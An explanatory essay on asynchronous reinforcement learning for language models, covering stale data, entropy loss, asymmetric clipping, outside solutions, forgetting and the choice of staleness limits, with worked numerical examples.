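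Some comparisons also give the new method an advantage. PACE's largest reported gain, from 29.2% to 47.9% on maths with code, comes from comparing a run on six GPUs with an ordinary asynchronous run on four. Li and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, chosen on the same tests, so all their scores are somewhat too high. But all four papers report that uncorrected stale data can do serious damage and that a suitable correction can prevent most of it.

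### Why training can make answers less varied

Fresh data make training more stable, but a model that trains only on its own answers can get better only at approaches it already tries. If the correct approach to a problem appears in one in 1,000 answers, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including it.

Language models usually explore by sampling each token from their own probabilities, so they explore less as those probabilities become concentrated. They don't usually explore ε-greedily. Even at an exploration rate of 1%, a 2,000-token answer would contain about 20 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, which would usually ruin it.

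Suppose a model uses approach A on 60% of attempts and B on 10%, and fails with something else on the other 30%. A works half the time and B works 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.38. For a policy that chooses between approaches with a softmax, the gradient for each one is

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where p_i is its probability, r_i is its success rate and r̄ is the average reward. This gives 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 for A and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for B. Training initially favours A, although B is better, because the model samples A more often. With exact gradients, B would eventually overtake A. With a limited number of samples, B may become too rare to appear before this happens.

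Entropy measures this loss of variety. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and entropy H followed a simple relation when nothing was done to preserve entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As entropy falls to zero and the model's outputs lose their variety, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a, so further training helps little.

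Training can also raise a model's score with one answer per problem while reducing its coverage, the share of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 5%. After training, it solves the first on 90% and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one answer per problem rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 128 answers per problem, the average chance of at least one correct answer falls from almost 100% to 50%.

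In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts, but solved fewer problems when given many. However, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks can produce solutions that the original model doesn't find even with many attempts. Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve may therefore depend on how developers train it.

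Asymmetric clipping is one way to slow the loss of diversity. PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability has most effect on rare tokens. The objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one batch, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. If a token reached the upper limit in every batch, it would need 16 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 at the usual limit. Relaxing the lower limit as well would let the trainer remove rare tokens faster.

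Li and colleagues use these limits but don't test their effect separately. With stale data, a higher upper limit also lets each batch move the policy further from the one that generated the answers, so the gain in variety may come with less stable training.

A designer can also add an entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues did not use one, and Xu and colleagues used a very small one. A large bonus has the same drawback as choosing tokens at random, since most of the vocabulary would make no sense at any given point in a text.

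### Solutions from other models

Answers from a stronger model or a human expert can show the model approaches it would rarely or never try. If all eight of its own answers to a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Adding one correct outside solution gives that solution an advantage of 2.83 and each wrong answer −0.35, so the model can learn from the problem.

Ordinary importance weighting would remove most of this benefit. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution half the probability that the stronger model gave it, the solution's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Unfamiliar solutions therefore count least, even though they may be the most useful.

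*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) mixes a stronger model's solutions with the model's own answers and changes the importance weights so that unlikely tokens still affect training. It reported better results on maths tests than training on the model's own answers alone. The changed weights no longer give a correct average under the model's policy, so the method accepts some bias to help the model learn new approaches.

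A simpler method is to train the model to imitate outside solutions before reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues did this with both of their models, using 2,000 examples for the search task. Imitation gives the model a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, much as records from a safe controller can give a robot a starting policy without dangerous trials.

Training on solutions from an outside source can teach a model to copy steps that it can't continue correctly by itself. These solutions are most useful on problems where the model's own answers almost always fail. Once several answers in each sampled group succeed, the model's own data provide a learning signal and include its typical mistakes, which may be missing from an expert's solutions.

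### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could do before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning on a model's own answers with supervised training on given answers. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting closely followed how far the trained policy had moved from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them on the new task.

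Learning from its own correct answers can change a model less than learning from outside solutions, even if both make it equally accurate. Suppose a model answers correctly in style A 40% of the time and in style B 1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Reinforcing its own correct answers can make it always correct while keeping the two styles in their original proportions, for a KL divergence from the old policy of log(1/0.41), or about 0.9. If it learns from outside solutions that all use style B, it also becomes always correct, but the divergence is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

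Training a model on its own fresh outputs tends to build on answers it already gives. This can prevent the model from finding new approaches, but it also limits the change to the rest of its behaviour.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. They attributed this to on-policy data rather than to other features, such as an explicit penalty on moving away from the original policy. But their results suggest that approximately on-policy data can be enough to reduce forgetting. If so, the evidence on forgetting is a reason to prefer the model's own answers over another model's, but only a weak reason to avoid answers it generated a few updates earlier.

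On-policy data may not be needed to limit forgetting. In a small test problem, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the answers that would solve the task with the least change to the policy. Supervised training on these answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting may therefore depend on how far the policy moves from the original, and on-policy training is one way to keep it close. A developer could also protect old abilities directly by mixing in examples of earlier tasks, which are off-policy data.

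Even a small divergence from the original policy on the new task could damage an important ability elsewhere, such as refusing dangerous requests, so a developer has to test those abilities separately. If the model almost never solves the new task, it can't learn the task while staying close to its original policy.

### Choosing how old the data may be

A designer can start with the lowest staleness that keeps the processors busy, because older data add risk without saving time. Huang and colleagues found no further gain in speed above a staleness of about 10, and Xu and colleagues put the usual limit at 16.

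The more time asynchronous training saves per step, the less each stale update has to achieve for training to be faster overall. With PACE, an asynchronous step took 28 seconds and a synchronous one took 97, so asynchronous training is faster if each update achieves more than 29% as much as a synchronous one. On COPC's maths task, the steps took 239 and 411 seconds respectively, so the threshold is 58%. If answers are short and similar in length, synchronous training wastes little time and the threshold is close to 100%.

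Long answers favour asynchronous training because synchronous training has to wait for them to finish, but they also make importance weights more uneven. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used a staleness of only 2 on their longest task, and they still saved the most time there. Fresher data also helps when the learning rate is high, because the policy changes more with each update.

If the effective sample size falls or gradients become more similar during training, the designer has reason to lower the staleness limit or the learning rate before accuracy drops. If the effective sample size is low even with fresh data, the designer should first look for differences between the generating and training programs. If entropy is falling while many problems remain unsolved, fresher data won't help much, but the designer can try asymmetric clipping or outside solutions on those problems.

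The case for fresh data is stronger if the model can do harm while it trains. Suppose an update makes the model issue a harmful command in 1% of its answers, and each batch has 512 answers. With synchronous training, the next update can penalise the command after about five uses. With a staleness of 10 updates, the model may issue it about 50 times before an update penalises it. Pausing generation as soon as a monitor detects such a command would avoid most of this delay, whatever the staleness limit.
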